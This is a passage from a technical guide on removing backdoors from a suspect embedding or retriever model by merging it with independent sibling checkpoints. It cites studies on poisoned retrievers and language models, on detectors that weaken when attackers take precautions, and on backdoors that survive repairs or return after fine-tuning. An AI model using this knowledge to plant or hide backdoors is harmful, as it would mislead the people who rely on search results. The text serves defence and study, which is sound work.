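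The parents also need the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into numbered pieces called tokens. An embedding model stores one vector per token in a table, and the token's number determines its row. If row 500 stands for "cat" in one checkpoint and "tax" in another, the mean of the two rows represents neither word. Some trainers add tokens, so the owner should compare the tokenizer files rather than rely on the model's name. The parents must also use the same method to turn a text into one vector and the same fixed instruction, if any, before a query.

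If the siblings come from different trainers, one attacker is less likely to have supplied several of them. Using siblings with different training data also makes a shared poisoned data set less likely, but doesn't rule this out, because many teams use the same public collections. The film-review tests by Arora and colleagues suggest that the repair can still work when the training data differ, if there are at least three siblings.

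### Finding copies and descendants

A hub page gives only the uploader's account of a model's ancestry, so the owner should also compare the weights. The simplest test is the cosine similarity between each pair of task vectors. Exact copies score 1. Suppose someone has trained the suspect further and uploaded it under a new name, and the extra training added a change r times as long as the suspect's task vector, at right angles to it. The similarity between the two task vectors is then

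1 / √(1 + r²)

This is 0.995 for r = 0.1 and 0.89 for r = 0.5. Separately trained siblings usually score much lower, about 0.55 in the CLIP tests by Pawlak and colleagues. A pair that scores 0.9 almost certainly has a common history, so the owner should keep only one of them.

Two models with a lower score can still share an ancestor. Suppose two people start from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, and each adds an unrelated change equal in length to that checkpoint's task vector. Their task vectors will have a similarity of 0.5, slightly below that of the independent CLIP models. No single threshold will suit every kind of embedding model, so the owner should first measure a few pairs with well-documented histories and then see which candidate pairs stand out.

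Exact matches between individual weights are stronger evidence of shared ancestry. If many weights have the same value in two checkpoints, and that value differs from the base model's, the checkpoints probably share a fine-tuned ancestor, since separate training runs rarely produce the same numbers. The vectors of rare tokens are a good place to look because later training seldom changes them much. Low-precision number formats produce some matches by chance, so this test also needs an unrelated pair of checkpoints for comparison.

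None of these comparisons can rule out a backdoor shared by two models, because a backdoor may be a very small part of what fine-tuning changed. For example, suppose two task vectors of length 1 have a similarity of 0.550. Adding the same backdoor vector to both, with length 0.1 and at right angles to both, raises the similarity only to 0.554, which is far too small a change to notice.

Measurements on language models give similar results. *Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scored fine-tuned models by how strongly their weight changes aligned with known backdoor vectors. Clean models scored 0.49 on average and those with a backdoor from poisoned data scored 0.54, with a spread of 0.10 to 0.15 in each group. Models whose weights the attacker had edited directly scored 2.11. Weight comparison may therefore expose some direct edits, but a model that learned its backdoor from data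 can look almost exactly like a clean one.

### How much weight to give the suspect

Equal weights are a sensible start because the owner doesn't know which parents have a backdoor. With n parents, any unequal weighting gives at least one parent a weight above 1/n, and that parent may be backdoored. Four parents are a reasonable minimum given the classifier results, and more are better as long as they are independent.

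The owner may want to give the suspect more weight, for instance because it is the best of the parents at the owner's task. If the suspect has weight w and no other parent shares its backdoor, the merge keeps a share w of the backdoor vector. In the earlier invented example, where tenth place required 0.70, the attacker's on-topic document then scores

0.60 + 0.35w

With four equally weighted parents, it scores 0.69 and stays out of the top ten. If the owner raises the suspect's weight to 40%, it scores 0.74 and returns to the top ten.

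Experiments on image classifiers show the same danger. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, blended repaired models with their backdoored originals. With ordinary repairs, the attack success rate (ASR) tended to exceed 20% once the original made up more than half of the blend. If the repair had used real triggered images with correct labels, the ASR stayed at 2% or less until the original's share passed about 80%. A sibling has had no such training against the trigger, so an owner shouldn't count on the larger margin.

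Choosing the weights by retrieval score is risky because the score measures only results on ordinary queries, not the backdoor. Tuning will therefore give the suspect more weight whenever it is the best retriever. The owner should set an upper limit on the suspect's weight before any tuning and apply it in every layer. If the merge is good enough only above that limit, merging is the wrong repair for this model.

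### Rebuilding the index and testing ordinary retrieval

After merging, the owner encodes every document again and switches queries and documents to the merged model at the same time. The owner also needs to recompute any other stored vectors, such as cached queries, and retrain any classifier that was trained on the old embeddings. For a large collection, this will take far more compute than the averaging.

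Public benchmarks are a poor guide to whether the merged model suits a particular collection. A better test is to run the suspect, each sibling and the merge on the same few hundred real queries from the owner, have people mark which documents are relevant, and compare nDCG@10. If the per-query difference between two models has a standard deviation of 25 points, 300 queries give a margin of error of about three points on the average difference. With that margin, the test can detect a badly matched merge but may miss a small loss.

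### What an owner can check without the trigger

A good score on ordinary queries is no evidence that the backdoor is gone. In the untargeted attacks by Xu and colleagues, planting the backdoor changed the F1 score on clean questions by at most 1.92 points, sometimes upwards. For example, Contriever backdoored with the trigger word "how" scored 52.9 on clean HotpotQA questions, compared with 51.0 for the original, but only 24.7 when the trigger was present.

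Some backdoors leave traces in ordinary use. The Pavia Cathedral article, for example, turned up for questions without the trigger. An owner could run several thousand varied queries through the merged model, count how often each document reaches the top results, and inspect any that keep appearing for unrelated queries. Some documents come up often in clean retrievers too, so the counts should be compared with those from a sibling model. This check takes little extra work once the indexes exist, but no study has tested it on a merged model.

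Query logs may contain the trigger. Xu and colleagues tested 90 ordinary, unmodified questions that happened to include "author", one of their triggers. The agents' F1 scores were 13.9 to 34.7 points lower with the backdoored retrievers than with the originals. An owner could therefore group past queries by the words they contain and look for words associated with unusually large disagreements between the suspect and its siblings. Any word that stands out is a possible trigger to try on the merge. If the trigger is a rare string that no ordinary user types, this search won't find it.

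Automatic detectors offer only limited reassurance. Xu and colleagues tested seven detectors on untargeted backdoors. When the attacker took precautions, the signal from five of them weakened substantially, while the backdoor kept working. The other two gave weak signals even without those precautions.

### Planting a test backdoor

The owner can also test the merging recipe on a backdoor they plant themselves. They train a private copy of the suspect to return a harmless document for a made-up word, merge the copy in place of the suspect, and measure where the document ranks for that word. If it is still in the top results, the recipe is too weak, and the owner needs more siblings or a lower weight for the suspect. After the test, they delete the copy and the test merge.

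Success is less informative, because it shows only that the recipe removes a backdoor of that strength, for that kind of document, when only one parent has it. The attacker's backdoor may be stronger, and several parents may share it. The owner can make the test harder by training the planted backdoor for longer or by choosing a document close to the subject of the query, but the test still doesn't measure the attacker's backdoor.

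The overwriting repair that Xu and colleagues tried removed the defender's planted backdoor but left the attacker's in place, so success on one does not guarantee success on the other. However, that repair trained directly against the planted backdoor. Averaging targets neither backdoor and dilutes both by the same factor, so the test with a planted backdoor is probably more informative for a merge than it was for that repair.

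In language models, too, removing one backdoor doesn't reliably remove another. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied models with eight backdoors each and trained them to ignore one trigger at a time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French, but removing a backdoor that made the model write a fixed sentence left the French one almost unchanged. The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived when the other kinds were removed.

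Each of the eight triggers consisted of three uncommon words, so the transfer might be even weaker between triggers of different forms. A retriever backdoor that always returns one document may resemble the fixed-sentence kind, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Can the backdoor come back?

A low ASR straight after a repair doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is gone for good. Min and colleagues tested five repairs on image classifiers. ANP prunes neurons, while I-BAU, FT-SAM and FST are forms of fine-tuning. BTI reconstructs the trigger and trains the model against it. After each repair, they fine-tuned the model briefly on data that included a few triggered images. These are the average ASRs over four attacks on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for a ResNet-18 model with 5% of its original training data poisoned:

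| Model | After the repair | After further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ANP | 1.5 | 83.9 |
| I-BAU | 2.9 | 98.3 |
| FT-SAM | 3.0 | 87.3 |
| FST | 0.7 | 93.9 |
| BTI | 1.5 | 92.1 |
| Repair with real triggered images, correctly labelled | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Clean model, never backdoored | 0.7 | 2.7 |

The clean model hardly changed under the same treatment, so the repaired models must have kept part of the backdoor. It did not always return fully. On ResNet-50, a larger network, one backdoor's ASR rose only to 17.9% after an I-BAU repair. Min and colleagues also designed a repair that moves the model further from the backdoored weights, and its average ASR rose only from 2.2% to 4.6% in the table's setting. That method needs a reconstructed trigger, which an owner who merges doesn't have.

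The five repairs did not include merging, and no test of this kind on an averaged model seems to have been published since. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a newer test on a vision-language model, comparing its own method with two existing pruning-based repairs. The pruned models regained a high attack success rate after retraining with as few as 50 poisoned examples, while the paper's method slowed the backdoor's return.

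Merged models may have a similar weakness, because averaging shrinks the backdoor vector without removing it. In the invented example, the on-topic document scored 0.6875 after a merge of four models, just below the cutoff of 0.70. Further training would need to restore less than 4% of the trigger's original boost to return the document to the top ten. An owner should therefore merge more siblings than the minimum needed to pass the tests.

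The realistic danger is that the owner poisons the model again by accident. Companies often fine-tune a retriever on their own subject, and they may add a public data set that contains the same poison. The owner should avoid the data sets that the suspect learned from and repeat all the checks after any later training. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* recommends testing models both before and after a merge, because a backdoor can lie dormant in a parent and checks on the parents alone can miss it.

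### Merging compared with the alternatives

Any change to the weights requires a new index, so merging has no advantage there over switching to another model. The options differ mainly in what the owner must have and must trust:

| Option | Requirements | Cost besides the new index | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a trusted checkpoint | One suitable model from a reliable source | Almost none | Loses what only the suspect had learned |
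| Retrain from the base | A clean base model and clean training data | About 29 GPU-hours for one 8-billion-parameter model in NVIDIA's recipe | Public data may contain the same poison |
| Merge with siblings | At least three independent siblings | Minutes of averaging, plus the checks | No test on retrievers; fails if too many parents share the backdoor |
| Use ProtoPurify | The clean base and a pool of backdoor vectors for the same architecture | 5 to 10 minutes per model once the pool exists | No test on retrievers; some backdoors remain |

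For ProtoPurify, the method in *Plato's Form*, the defender builds a pool of backdoor vectors by training pairs of clean and backdoored models from one base. Averaging the vectors from each data set gives a set of prototypes. The method then picks the prototype most similar to the suspect model's task vector and finds the layer where the similarity rises sharply. From that layer upwards, it splits each weight change into simple components and shrinks those that align with the prototype. This selective edit is meant to avoid the severe loss of accuracy that came from subtracting a whole backdoor vector in a test in *From Parameters to Feature Space*.

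Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPurify on Llama 3 and Mistral, with five classification data sets and four attacks. The ASR was below 10% in 16 of the 40 classification tests and as high as 33.1% in the others, and in one case accuracy fell from 94.9% to 86.1%. These results are more mixed than the abstract, which claims an ASR below 10% and a loss of less than 3% in clean accuracy. The method also lowered accuracy by 1.6 and 2.6 points on two sets of clean models, so using it on a suspect model that has no backdoor can make that model less accurate.

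The same tests included *Lethe*, the group's earlier repair, which merges the suspect with one newly trained clean model. It left the ASR above 50% in 10 of the 40 tests, although the highest ASR reported in the original *Lethe* experiments was 6.6%. The comparison comes from researchers promoting a newer method, but it is another reason not to rely on a single sibling.

Using ProtoPurify on a retriever would first require a pool of retriever backdoors for the retriever's base model. Training ten pairs of 8-billion-parameter models would take nearly 600 GPU-hours, based on the training time in NVIDIA's recipe. That makes little sense for one suspect checkpoint, since retraining the retriever once would take about a twentieth of the compute. A hub or security company that examines many models with the same base could reuse the pool.

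Replacing the suspect checkpoint is better than repairing it when a trusted checkpoint performs almost as well, or when the owner can't verify the base model or find three independent siblings. An untested repair is not good enough where a planted document could cause serious harm, as in a medical search system. An owner with clean training data should retrain.

Merging is less useful for preserving a skill that only the suspect checkpoint has, such as searching Icelandic court rulings, because averaging dilutes that skill along with the backdoor. Some of the skill may survive, and the test on ordinary queries will show how much. Merging makes most sense for an owner who has several independent checkpoints for the same task, doesn't trust any one of them enough to use it alone, and has no clean data for training another.
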